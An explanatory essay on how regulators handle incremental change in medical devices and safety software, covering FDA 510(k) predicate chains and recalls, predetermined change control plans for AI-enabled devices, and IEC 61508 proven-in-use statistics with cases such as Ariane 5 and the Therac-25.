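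The type of device can change as well as its failure rate. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, use "predicate creep" for a series of small changes that ends in a device quite unlike the first. They traced the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, through a network of 50 devices under 15 of the agency's product codes. Most of the early ones are ordinary surgical instruments. One has the product code for surgical gauze and another has the code for operating tables. A new code marks a new type of device, though not necessarily a more dangerous one, and shows how much devices can change through a chain of comparisons alone.

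### The ancestry of a metal hip

The best-known case is the DePuy ASR XL, an artificial hip in which a metal ball moves against a metal cup. The FDA cleared it in July 2008 without a clinical study. By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales had reported that surgeons had to replace or repair about 13 percent of these hips within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the device worldwide that year.

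*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces one implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 different devices, to three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), surgeons had stopped using all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

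Drift explains this failure only in part. The family began with poor devices, so even a perfect copy of them would have been a poor hip. The ASR XL also combined three features that earlier devices had offered only separately. Ardaugh and colleagues call this a split predicate, but the FDA's ban on split predicates would not necessarily stop a maker from combining features of several hips, because the hips share an intended use. The family tree can't show how much of the 13 percent came from the original devices, the combination of features or drift.

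The Australian joint registry exposed the ASR XL's problem through a different kind of comparison. It compared the device with all conventional total hips, and the difference was visible after nine months. The registry first reported the problem in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared the device, so some of the operations behind that report must have taken place before the clearance.

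### Surgical mesh

Surgeons use mesh to reinforce weak tissue, for instance when repairing a hernia. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced the predicates of all 77 meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, going as far back as the agency's public records allowed. The typical mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes with any predicate on record, 52 led back to devices sold before 1976. Missing records prevented the study from tracing the other 22 that far. One old product, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants.

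They also looked for evidence of safety in the records of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each, and found no clinical data for any of them. Summaries for three of the meshes mentioned laboratory tests but gave no results. Makers may have submitted more to the FDA than the agency published, so this finding covers only what outsiders can check.

Makers had recalled three of the ancestral meshes for flaws in design or materials that seriously harmed patients. These three were fewer than 1 percent of the ancestors, yet 12 of the 74 new meshes (16 percent) descended from at least one of them. Such links are likely when a device has many ancestors. If the three recalls had fallen at random among the 400 ancestral devices, a mesh with 33 ancestors would have had about a 23 percent chance of descending from at least one recalled device. The same caution applies to *The Interconnected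 Ancestral Network of Hip Arthroplasty Device Approval*, which links 32 of 51 recently approved hip devices to predicates that makers had recalled over their design. Neither study established how many of the descendants had inherited the flaw.

The timing in the mesh study is more worrying than the percentage. The three faulty meshes were on the market for three to five years before their recalls, and new meshes cited predicates that were on average only four and a half years old. A faulty design can therefore have several descendants before anyone discovers the fault.

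### Do descendants of recalled devices get recalled more often?

Two studies in a January 2023 issue of the medical journal *JAMA* compared recall rates rather than only tracing family trees. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia and colleagues, 2023) started with 156 devices that were cleared through the 510(k) pathway and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall grade, for faults likely to cause serious harm or death.

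The researchers could identify predicates for 127 of the 156 devices, and 56 of those 127 (44.1 percent) had used a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how often devices without recalls also had recalled predicates. Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices, and 50 of those 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

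The researchers then compared descendants of recalled predicates with matched controls. The descendants were 6.40 times as likely to have a Class I recall (95 percent confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40), a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The absolute risk may still be small. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found Class I recalls for 0.3 percent of 3,194 plastic surgery devices, and 6.4 times that rate would be about 2 percent.

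Several things other than an inherited flaw could produce the association:

- Some types of device are more dangerous than others, and a device and its predicate are usually of the same type. Matching removes this effect only as far as the matched characteristics capture it. The problem is a serious one in recall research: Dubin and colleagues found that the riskier devices that go through premarket approval had 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall.
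- A device and its predicate often come from the same company, with the same suppliers and factories. Companies have a reason to work this way. Nordqvist (2026), in *How medical device startups describe their products may affect clearance times*, reports on a study of 239 venture-backed firms, in which those that compared their second product with their own first one tended to get it cleared faster.
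- One faulty component can lead a company to recall a whole product line at once, and a recall of one model can prompt it to inspect the others more closely.

A shared component is a hazard that passes from one model to the next, so that explanation doesn't rule out a fault in the pathway. But the explanation has nothing to do with gradual decline. The study also covered only one generation in each direction (Yale Daily News, 2023), so it can't show what happens over ten.

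The timing of the recalls affects how much the makers could have known. According to Fierce Biotech's *A loophole in the FDA 510(k) clearance program grows family trees*, only about a quarter of the predicates were recalled before the next device was cleared. Kadakia told Vermont Public (2023) that makers kept citing a Biomet shoulder implant after its Class I recall in February 2017.

### Multiple predicates and newer ones

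The larger study uses a broader measure of recalls and finds smaller effects. In *Association between Regulatory Submission Characteristics and Recalls of Medical Devices*, Everhart, Sen and colleagues (2023) used an algorithm to extract the predicates from public documents for 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. By the end of 2020, 4,007 (11.4 percent) had had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. The researchers estimated how the probability of recall varied with the predicates a maker had cited.

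| Predicates cited | Change in recall probability | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more ongoing recalls, compared with none | 9.31 percentage points higher | 81.2% higher |
| One standard deviation more predicates | 1.25 points higher | 11.0% higher |
| Newest predicate older by one standard deviation | 0.78 points lower | 6.8% lower |

Only 0.8 percent of the devices, about 280, cited predicates with three or more ongoing recalls. Even if those predicates caused the entire increase, they would account for about 26 of the 4,007 recalls. Nearly 94 percent of devices cited no predicate under recall at the time, so most recalls need another explanation.

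The result for multiple predicates is consistent with the case of the ASR XL, which was a new combination of existing parts. Another possible explanation is that complicated devices need more predicates and also go wrong more often.

Everhart and colleagues found that devices citing older predicates were less likely to be recalled. This doesn't fit a simple account of drift, in which risk grows with the distance between a device and its predicate, since technology has had longer to change after an older predicate. An account based on the number of generations fits better, because citing an older device may skip several links in the chain. But the University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* suggests a reason that doesn't involve drift, which is that people know less about the safety of newer predicates, and these may have problems nobody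 has found yet. The mesh recalls, which came after three to five years, are consistent with that.

Eric Henry, a regulatory adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, raised two objections to the pair of studies (Schmitt 2023, *Expert*). The first is that a recall is often just a correction that makes the product safe again. This objection is stronger against Everhart and colleagues, who included Class II recalls, than against the Class I study. The second is that a maker can't know whether its predicate will later be recalled. That is a fair defence of the maker's conduct, but the newer device implanted in patients may still have the same fault.

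MedTech Dive notes that the two teams drew different conclusions. Kadakia's team called for stronger safeguards against problematic predicates. Everhart's team, whose analysis was exploratory, thought regulators would have to weigh several factors before changing the rules on which predicates makers can cite.

### The FDA's reply

In 2018 the FDA considered publishing a list of devices cleared by comparison with predicates more than ten years old, to push makers towards modern technology. It dropped the idea because of public comments. Its *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an old implant may have years of reassuring data behind it, whereas for software a newer predicate may have better security. The findings on predicate age suggest that the agency was right to drop the idea.

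The 2023 document is the draft guidance that Abbott and AdvaMed later asked the FDA to withdraw. In it, the agency recommends that a maker first list every legally acceptable predicate and then choose one that:

1. reached the market through well-established test methods;
2. has performed as safely as expected, judging by reports of injuries, deaths and malfunctions;
3. has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use;
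4. has had no recall related to its design.

The maker would explain the choice in the public summary of its submission. In one of the FDA's examples, the maker of a spinal implant prefers a predicate with 15 years on the market to one with three, because the older device has a longer safety record. In another, the only acceptable predicate for a bone-measuring device has had a design-related recall. The maker may still use that predicate, but describes the tests and design measures that address the fault.

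These checks are sensible, and the second example answers Henry's point about products that makers have fixed. But the checks apply only to the predicate itself. A maker could satisfy all four with a predicate whose own predicate had a serious recall. The checks also would not reveal a 63 percent decline spread evenly over ten devices, each performing about as well as people had come to expect.

The recommendations would not bind makers even in final form, and the FDA has not made finishing them a priority. In fiscal year 2026 the draft was on the agency's "under construction" list, the lowest of three, which holds guidance that the agency intends to develop "as resources permit", according to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)*.

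### Barring faulty ancestors or measuring from a fixed point

Critics of the pathway most often propose barring recalled devices from serving as predicates. Under current law, a voluntary recall doesn't disqualify a predicate, and most recalls are voluntary. RAPS reports that in 2012 the head of the FDA's device centre said the agency had to accept such predicates. Only Congress can change this, and a bill to do so, introduced about a decade before the *JAMA* studies, failed.

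A rule against directly citing a device as a predicate after a serious design-related recall would take little effort and be hard to object to, provided it made an exception for faults the maker had fixed. But it would do little, because it would come too late for descendants already on sale, and few makers cite a predicate that is under recall. Extending the rule to the whole family tree would exclude more devices, but mostly the wrong ones. It could have excluded 32 of the 51 recent hip devices without anyone checking whether they shared the flaw.

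A bar would also give companies another reason to avoid describing a withdrawal as a safety matter. When DePuy withdrew the ASR XL in Australia in 2009, it cited "declining demand".

More usefully, Zargar and Carr propose that the FDA publish every device's complete ancestry. The FDA now lists only immediate predicates, so tracing a family takes weeks of reading. With the full tree, the FDA and manufacturers could find all of a recalled device's descendants and check each for the same fault, including those already in patients.

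None of this limits drift when every ancestor is in good standing. To limit it, makers would have to compare each new device with a fixed reference, as aviation authorities want to do with the reference type design. In the invented example, a limit of 5 percent from the first device would still be 5 percent after ten generations. No trial could enforce a limit that small, but a trial with 2,500 patients in each group would have a good chance of detecting the decline before it went much beyond 63 percent.

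The fixed anchor has to be good, though. The McKee-Farrar hip, for example, would have been a bad one for the ASR XL. An old anchor can also permit devices much worse than the best now available, and comparison with it doesn't measure hazards that the original device didn't have. A regulator would therefore need to assess the anchor independently, replace it from time to time and repeat the full assessment whenever it does so.

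A new device can also be compared with a fixed standard instead of an earlier device. In 2018 the FDA discussed steering makers towards either more modern predicates or "objective performance criteria", which are fixed results that any device of a given type should achieve. Citeline's *Proposed FDA Guidance Would Provide Alternate Route For 510(k) Applications* describes an FDA proposal to let certain devices reach the market without direct comparison with a predicate. Such criteria suit familiar products whose important risks engineers can measure in a laboratory. For a hip implant, the most important measure is how many patients need another operation, and finding that out requires following patients over time. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013) quotes Redberg, one of the researchers who traced the ASR XL's predicates, calling for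 randomised trials of high-risk devices. Trials would remove much of the saving that makes the 510(k) pathway attractive, so the case for them is strongest where a failed device is hard to remove.

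## How device makers get future changes approved in advance

A company that changes its own cleared device doesn't always have to repeat the 510(k) comparison. Under 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), it needs a new clearance if the change "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device" or is a major change in intended use. The company decides for itself whether a change meets either condition. If it decides against a new submission, it records its reasoning and sells the changed device. The FDA may never see that record unless an inspector asks for it.

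A change meant to make a device much better also needs a new clearance, because a significant effect can be good or bad. According to the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017), if the initial risk assessment finds that a change could have a significant effect, the maker must submit a 510(k) even if the device then passes every test. If the maker has decided not to submit one, an unexpected test result should make it reconsider.

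### Four questions about a software change

The guidance takes the maker through these questions in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker documents it and normally needs no clearance.
2. Does the change only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, the result is the same.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of significant harm that the cleared device doesn't already control, or call for a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker normally needs a new clearance.
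4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker again normally needs a new clearance.

In one of the FDA's examples for the third question, a surgical robot stops when the readings from its position sensors differ by more than a set amount. The maker loosens that limit to reduce false alarms and finds in its own analysis that the instrument still stops within a safe distance. The maker needs a new clearance anyway because it has altered a safeguard against serious injury.

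Under the guidance, the software's structure also matters. Changes to code designed as separate modules are less likely to have unintended effects elsewhere than changes to loosely organised code. A complete rewrite of the core algorithm may need a new clearance even if the performance claims and known risks stay the same, because it could affect performance indirectly. Retraining a neural network looks more like such a rewrite than like an edit to one module, since it can adjust every weight.

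Makers must also count small changes together. They compare each new version with the device described in their most recent clearance, and submit once the accumulated differences cross the threshold. This gives them a fixed reference, which a chain of predicates lacks, but the next clearance replaces it, so the rule limits drift between clearances but not over a series of them.

### Why the FDA created change control plans

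The ordinary rule suits products that seldom change. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same in use. But developers of machine-learning software expect to retrain it as they collect more data, usually to make it more accurate, and a significant improvement requires a new clearance. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* that the median 510(k) review of such a device took 151 days in 2024.

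In 2019 the FDA proposed that makers describe future updates in a "predetermined change control plan" included in the original submission. Congress wrote the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. A maker needs no new submission for a change that is consistent with a plan the FDA has authorised. The device must keep its intended use and, if it came through the 510(k) pathway, remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

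Section 515C applies to devices in general, but the FDA wrote its detailed guidance for those that use AI. It published the first final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in 2024 (FDA, 2024) and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three-part plan (FDA, 2025). Makers can use these plans in the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval pathways, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

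### What a plan contains

The first part describes the modifications. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as better accuracy on the same kind of image, compatibility with more scanners, or better performance in a group of patients for whom data used to be scarce. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether every customer will get the same version, and whether people or software will carry out the updates. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates, but suggests that makers limit how far these can go.

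The second part, the modification protocol, is the most detailed. It covers four stages of an update:

- **Data.** The maker explains how it will collect new cases and establish the right answer for each. It keeps the test cases apart from those used in training, and generally takes them from different hospitals or clinics.
- **Retraining.** The maker identifies which parts of the software may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data.
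- **Testing.** The maker fixes the performance measures, statistical tests and pass marks in advance. It compares the new version with both the original device and the latest modified one, and checks that performance it did not mean to change has held up.
- **Release.** The maker explains how it will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and watch for problems afterwards.

If an update misses its pass mark and the maker can't trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the update.

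The third part is an impact assessment, which sets out the benefits and risks of each modification, how the modifications might affect one another, and their combined effect. For a device with several planned changes, this guards against approving each one separately and overlooking their joint effect, which the Joint Authorities Technical Review found had happened with the 737 MAX.

Under a plan, the maker tests the finished device again after retraining, and the FDA decides in advance whether those tests would be good enough. This differs from the argument used for a changed aircraft because the maker doesn't have to show that retraining affects only an identifiable part of the network. The maker still has to assume that the tests cover every effect that matters.

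To guard against drift, Section 515C also requires a company that cites such a device as a predicate to compare its own device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. However, the predicate's maker can later obtain a new clearance for the updated device, which can then serve as a predicate itself. The FDA asks for a summary of the earlier updates but doesn't intend to review again whether they were adequate. The updated device can therefore become a predicate partly on the basis of test results that only its maker has examined in detail.

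### Retraining on images from new X-ray machines

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that examines chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspect images up the radiologist's queue. The software was validated for specific X-ray machines. The maker's plan allows two modifications: retraining to raise sensitivity (the share of misplaced tubes that the software catches) to a stated level, and use with additional machines.

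Suppose the maker collects images from the new machines and retrains the model. The table applies the FDA's rules to several possible outcomes.

| Update | What the maker may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity rises to the planned level | Release it | The plan lists the change, and the update passed the planned test |
| Accuracy on the new machines is statistically equivalent to accuracy on the old ones | Release it | The same |
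| The update misses its pass mark | Keep the existing version | The protocol makes release depend on the test |
| The maker changes its method for establishing the right answers | Make a new submission | The plan lists the change, but the maker did not follow the protocol |
| The model also learns to detect a collapsed lung | Make a new submission | The plan does not mention this task |

The FDA applies the last of these rules even though, in its example, the software detects collapsed lungs as accurately as misplaced tubes, and the maker trained it on the same database of images. The agency has good reason to be strict, because it never reviewed how the maker would establish which patients have a collapsed lung, what accuracy would be acceptable, or what might happen to a patient whose X-ray the software left at the back of the queue.

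If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally be "adulterated" and "misbranded", legal terms for products that may not be sold and that the FDA can act to seize. Changing the plan itself will generally require another submission.

### A real update under a plan

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update to Fibresolve, a system that analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change control plan.

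The first version used only the scan. The second adds another neural network with a different internal structure, which also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of that information is missing, the software uses the first version. This update shows that a plan can allow much of the model to change while the task and the tests stay the same.

The researchers, who include staff of the company that makes Fibresolve, ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

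| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity (share of patients without the disease whom the software correctly clears) | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The two versions disagreed about ten patients, and the figures imply that the new one was right about eight of them. This is too little evidence to establish an improvement, but the protocol required only evidence that the new version was not worse by ten percentage points or more, and the update passed easily. Ten points is a generous margin for sensitivity, because a fall from 41 to 31 percent would mean missing about a quarter of the patients the old version caught. The comparison with the original device limits how far such losses can accumulate over several updates. Fibresolve's updates must also meet the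 original study's minimum standards, although the minimum for sensitivity was only 30 percent.

The study's main weakness is that it reused the patients from the company's validation of the first version. Neither version was trained on them, so the comparison is fair. But a company that tests many candidate updates on the same patients and releases the best will sometimes pick one that scored best by chance. The scans were also collected between 2005 and 2018, so good results on them are weak evidence about performance with newer scanners or a different mix of patients.

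### What makes a plan possible

Fibresolve's maker could write a workable plan because the software either indicates the disease in a patient or doesn't. It can make only two kinds of error, missing the disease or indicating it in someone who doesn't have it, so two percentages cover most of what a regulator wants to know. Those percentages remain relevant after an update because the intended use stays the same.

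The maker also had reliable diagnoses to test against. Surgeons had taken lung tissue from 94.7 percent of the 300 patients, and specialists had settled each diagnosis using that tissue and later follow-up. Such data are expensive, so makers have reason to reuse them. The FDA's guidance asks makers to explain how newer data will supplement or replace the old, so that the tests continue to represent current patients and care.

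Even with a narrow task, a fixed test can miss a change in behaviour. In another of the FDA's examples, a maker retrains software that raises an alarm when a hospital patient becomes unstable. The results on the planned measures are the same as before, but the maker notices that the software can now also predict instability before it begins. The maker needs a new submission to advertise this ability. The planned measures alone would not have revealed this useful change, and they might not reveal a harmful one either.

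### How many makers use them

Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries of 28 of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent. Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices. The low figure is unsurprising because the guidance became final only in December of that year. But Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found that most makers of devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had no plan either. The researchers called this a "missed opportunity" to improve performance, according to RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*.

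Almarie and colleagues suggest that makers are unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. Some may also have no planned updates specific enough to describe in advance, or may prefer to make a new submission when they change the device. Neither study shows how well the plans work. Finding out would require following devices through several updates.

Outsiders would also find it hard to check. The FDA recommends that public summaries describe the planned changes, the tests and the required performance. But only 49 of the 168 summaries from 2024 gave both sensitivity and specificity for the device as first authorised, and only 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the data. Without published performance figures for the original device, a doctor can't tell whether an update has made it better or worse.

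### Broader guidance and language models

Change control plans are the most settled part of the FDA's policy on AI devices. IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Medical Device Authorization Pathways* counts 1,614 entries on the agency's list of such devices in September 2026, when its wider guidance on them was still in draft. *From Bench to Bedside* explains that the draft includes plans for monitoring devices in use to detect data drift, where the cases a model receives gradually diverge from those it was trained on. This monitoring could catch some problems that a fixed test set misses.

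The European Union's AI Act also doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider defined at the first one. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act doesn't specify how detailed the definition has to be, and the paper treats the FDA's plans as the most developed model to follow.

Little published work yet applies these plans to general language models. In August 2026, the FDA was still asking for views on devices that use them, but some of these devices are already reaching patients. IntuitionLabs' *Predetermined Change Control Plan* describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as the first medical software to put patients in direct contact with a large language model.

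A company that builds a device on another developer's language model may want to replace that model whenever a new version appears. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan does not allow unrestricted model replacement or new intended uses. The Fibresolve case suggests a plan could cover a specified replacement if the device does one job with checkable answers, such as extracting a drug dose from a doctor's note. For a device that talks freely with patients, the maker would first have to define what counts as a good answer and collect enough test conversations to represent what patients might ask.

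## What failure-free operation proves about unchanged software

Change control plans depend on testing each new version, whereas the proven-in-use argument of IEC 61508 depends on the service record of unchanged software.

### Three routes for software that already exists

IEC 61508 grades safety functions, such as closing a valve when a tank overheats, by how reliably they must work, from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to SIL 4. It limits the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for functions that rarely have to act, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for those that work continuously. A SIL 2 function must fail on fewer than 1 in 100 demands, or have less than one dangerous failure per million hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter.

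A SIL applies to a whole function, including its sensors and valves. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) argues that the software inherits a numerical target from the function it serves. The standard recommends development methods for each level but doesn't require anyone to demonstrate that the software meets its target, and Ladkin and Littlewood knew of very few cases in which a developer had done so.

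A developer who wants to reuse existing software has three routes. Under Route 1S, the developer shows that the software was built to the standard. Under Route 3S, an assessor examines software that was developed in some other way. Under Route 2S, the developer shows that the software is proven in use by meeting the requirements in clause 7.4.10 of part 2. The software must have a clearly restricted function, and the evidence must come from one specific configuration, used in conditions the same as the new ones or sufficiently close to them. Annex D of part 7 explains the statistics but is only advisory.

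Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"*, objected that a test of sufficient similarity was too lax. The German standards committee drafted stricter conditions that July for a new edition then planned for 2016, according to a message from Ladkin in Loebl (2013), *Proposed rewrite of IEC 61508 "proven in use" assessment conditions for SW*.

That edition is still not out. Voting on it closed on November 13, 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. According to IEC (2026), the new part 3 absorbs a 2016 specification on reusing software, extends it to the two highest levels and adds requirements on regression testing. IEC (2026) also lists new wording, explanations and examples for Annex D. Route 2S was still in the draft of part 2 circulated for a vote (IEC, 2025).

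### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a protection system fails on each demand with probability p, independently of what happened before. The chance that it handles n demands in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n.

An assessor can claim with 95 percent confidence that p is below some limit if the failure-free record would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring with p exactly at that limit. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is about −3, so n is about 3/p. For 99 percent confidence, ln 0.01 is about −4.6, so n is about 4.6/p. The same figures hold for continuous operation, with hours in place of demands and a failure rate in place of p.

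Ladkin and Littlewood tabulate the results, and Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, matches them to the levels.

| Level | Highest pfd | Clean demands for 95% | For 99% | Highest failure rate per hour | Clean hours for 95% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 30 | 46 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
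| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 460 million |

These figures are for the least strict value in each level's range. In the Annex D table, as Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce it in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, almost all the figures are ten times as large, which matches the calculation for the strictest value.

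It matters whether an assessor counts hours or demands. Loebl had to review a company's case for putting its software in new American reactors, which was that the software had run for four or five decades without a failure. Fifty years at one site is 438,000 hours, enough for SIL 1 in continuous use. But if the software's job were to shut down a reactor, and it had needed to do so once a year, the record would be 50 demands without a failure, which is also only enough for SIL 1.

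Cars accumulate hours much faster. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, has its own proven-in-use argument in clause 14 of part 8. For its strictest level, it requires about 1.2 billion hours without an observable incident to support a rate below one incident per billion hours. The factor is 1.2 instead of 3 because the standard requires only 70 percent confidence, not 95. A million cars driven 400 hours a year would accumulate that many hours in three years.

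A 95 percent confidence level describes how rarely the method would mislead an assessor. The assessor can turn it into a probability that this particular software is good enough only if they had some belief about the software before seeing the record. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to state that belief openly. In their model, an observer who starts in complete ignorance and then sees t₀ hours without failure should give the software a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of surviving another t hours. For this observer, software that has run 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting 1,000 more and about a 9 percent chance of lasting 10,000 more. The rule of 3/p also gives this observer a 95 percent probability that the software is good enough.

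### What has to be true of the record

The derivation holds only if the software is the same in the old use and the new, and the inputs have the same distribution, meaning each kind turns up as often as before. No failure can have gone undetected. The statistical model also assumes that the chance of failure is constant from run to run and doesn't depend on the results of earlier runs.

Ladkin and Littlewood apply these conditions to the case of a client who wants to run a continuous SIL 3 function on an existing operating system. The client has detailed logs of about 100 million hours in which the function never failed. The table requires 46 million hours for 99 percent confidence, so the logs appear to be more than enough.

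But the model assumes that the system is as likely to fail in the next minute after a month of running as just after it starts. An operating system that gradually fills its memory becomes more likely to fail the longer it runs. The natural fix is to count each run, from start-up to shutdown, as one trial. If a typical run lasts 1,000 hours, the client then has 100,000 trials instead of 100 million hours. The input to each trial is the timed sequence of everything the system received during the run, which will almost never occur twice.

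A sample can be informative even if no item in it ever recurs, so long as future items come from the same source. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore go too far when they conclude that the future use would have to reproduce exactly the sequences in the logs. The client would still have to show that the future sequences come from the same source, though, and nobody has a good way to compare two distributions of month-long sequences when each sequence has occurred at most once. I expect an assessor would reject the claim for that reason.

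 Annex D nevertheless describes the approach as particularly suitable for operating systems, as Ladkin points out.

The second example involves a maintenance mode, which some critical software has. A technician enters it with a special combination of inputs, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records leave out time spent in this mode, and the new user may not know that it exists. Suppose the record shows 30,000 demands without a failure, enough for SIL 4, and the special combination happens to occur in 1 of every 1,000 demands at the new plant. The software will fail ten times as often as the record seemed to allow, although the old and new inputs match in every other respect.

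In the third example, a real case, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS. The program had no use for location, and the developer had tried to avoid any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of operation with a good GPS signal would have revealed the dependence, and nobody could have found it from a log that didn't record the signal.

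The conditions are easier to meet for software that does one short job and then resets. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of nuclear protection systems that start from a fixed state, read a brief series of measurements, act if necessary and return to the same state. Such software can use memory within a run, for instance to work out how fast a temperature is rising, as long as nothing carries over to the next run.

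### Ariane 5 and the Therac-25

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on June 4, 1996, less than a minute into its flight. Its guidance units used software from Ariane 4, including an alignment function that kept running for a while after lift-off. Ariane 5 didn't need the function after lift-off, but the engineers had left it in. According to the official inquiry, Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. A value related to that velocity became too large to store as a 16-bit number, and the active guidance unit shut down. The backup had already failed in the same way because it ran the same program.

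The change in use that led to the Ariane 5 accident was large in the variable that mattered, although Daniels and Tudor cite the accident as proof that even a small change can be catastrophic. Engineers could have found the change by running the software with Ariane 5's planned trajectory, but the inquiry found that nobody had done so. According to Loebl's notes, the software performed exactly as specified, so an assessor who counted only departures from the specification would have recorded no failure, even on the flight that destroyed the rocket.

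The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing at least three. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, had reused software from earlier models. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's 1993 investigation describes a fault that appeared when an operator edited the treatment settings quickly. The older Therac-20 had the same fault, but its independent hardware cut off the beam, so the fault only blew fuses. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of that protection.

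The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and hardware together. The record also failed the detection condition, since people who saw a blown fuse had no reason to count it as a dangerous software failure. The maker's safety analysis had excluded remaining software errors, partly on the grounds that testing and field use had reduced them.

### Can software failure be treated statistically at all?

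Daniels and Tudor think that most attempts to estimate software reliability statistically are mistaken. Metal parts wear out and vary from one to the next, but a program given the same inputs in the same state does the same thing every time, so in their view its reliability is either 1 or 0.

Ladkin (2015), in *Software, the Urn Model, and Failure*, answers the objection about determinism by comparing a program's inputs to balls in an urn. A ball is white if the program handles that input correctly and black if it doesn't. The colours never change, but a person drawing a ball at random still has a definite chance of getting a black one. The uncertainty is in which input comes next. Ladkin reports that engineers have used statistical methods of this kind successfully on protection systems in British nuclear plants.

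In one of their better objections, Daniels and Tudor describe a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter each time it runs and gives a wrong answer when the counter overflows. It will work 65,535 times, more than enough for SIL 4 in the table, and then certainly fail on the next run. The Therac-25 had a fault of this kind. Its software skipped a safety check when a one-byte counter returned to zero. Ladkin and Littlewood would exclude the program because its counter carries over from one run to the next. But an assessor who treats it as a black box may not know about the counter, so somebody has to examine the design before the failure-free runs can count as evidence.

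Their leap-year example is harder to answer. A program that mishandles February 29 could start on March 1, 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing in 2020. One copy's record is too short even for SIL 1. A hundred copies would accumulate 3.5 million hours, enough for SIL 2 at 95 percent confidence, and then all fail on the same day. The copies are not independent trials because they share a calendar. The same problem affects any record that an assessor builds from many copies over a short time.

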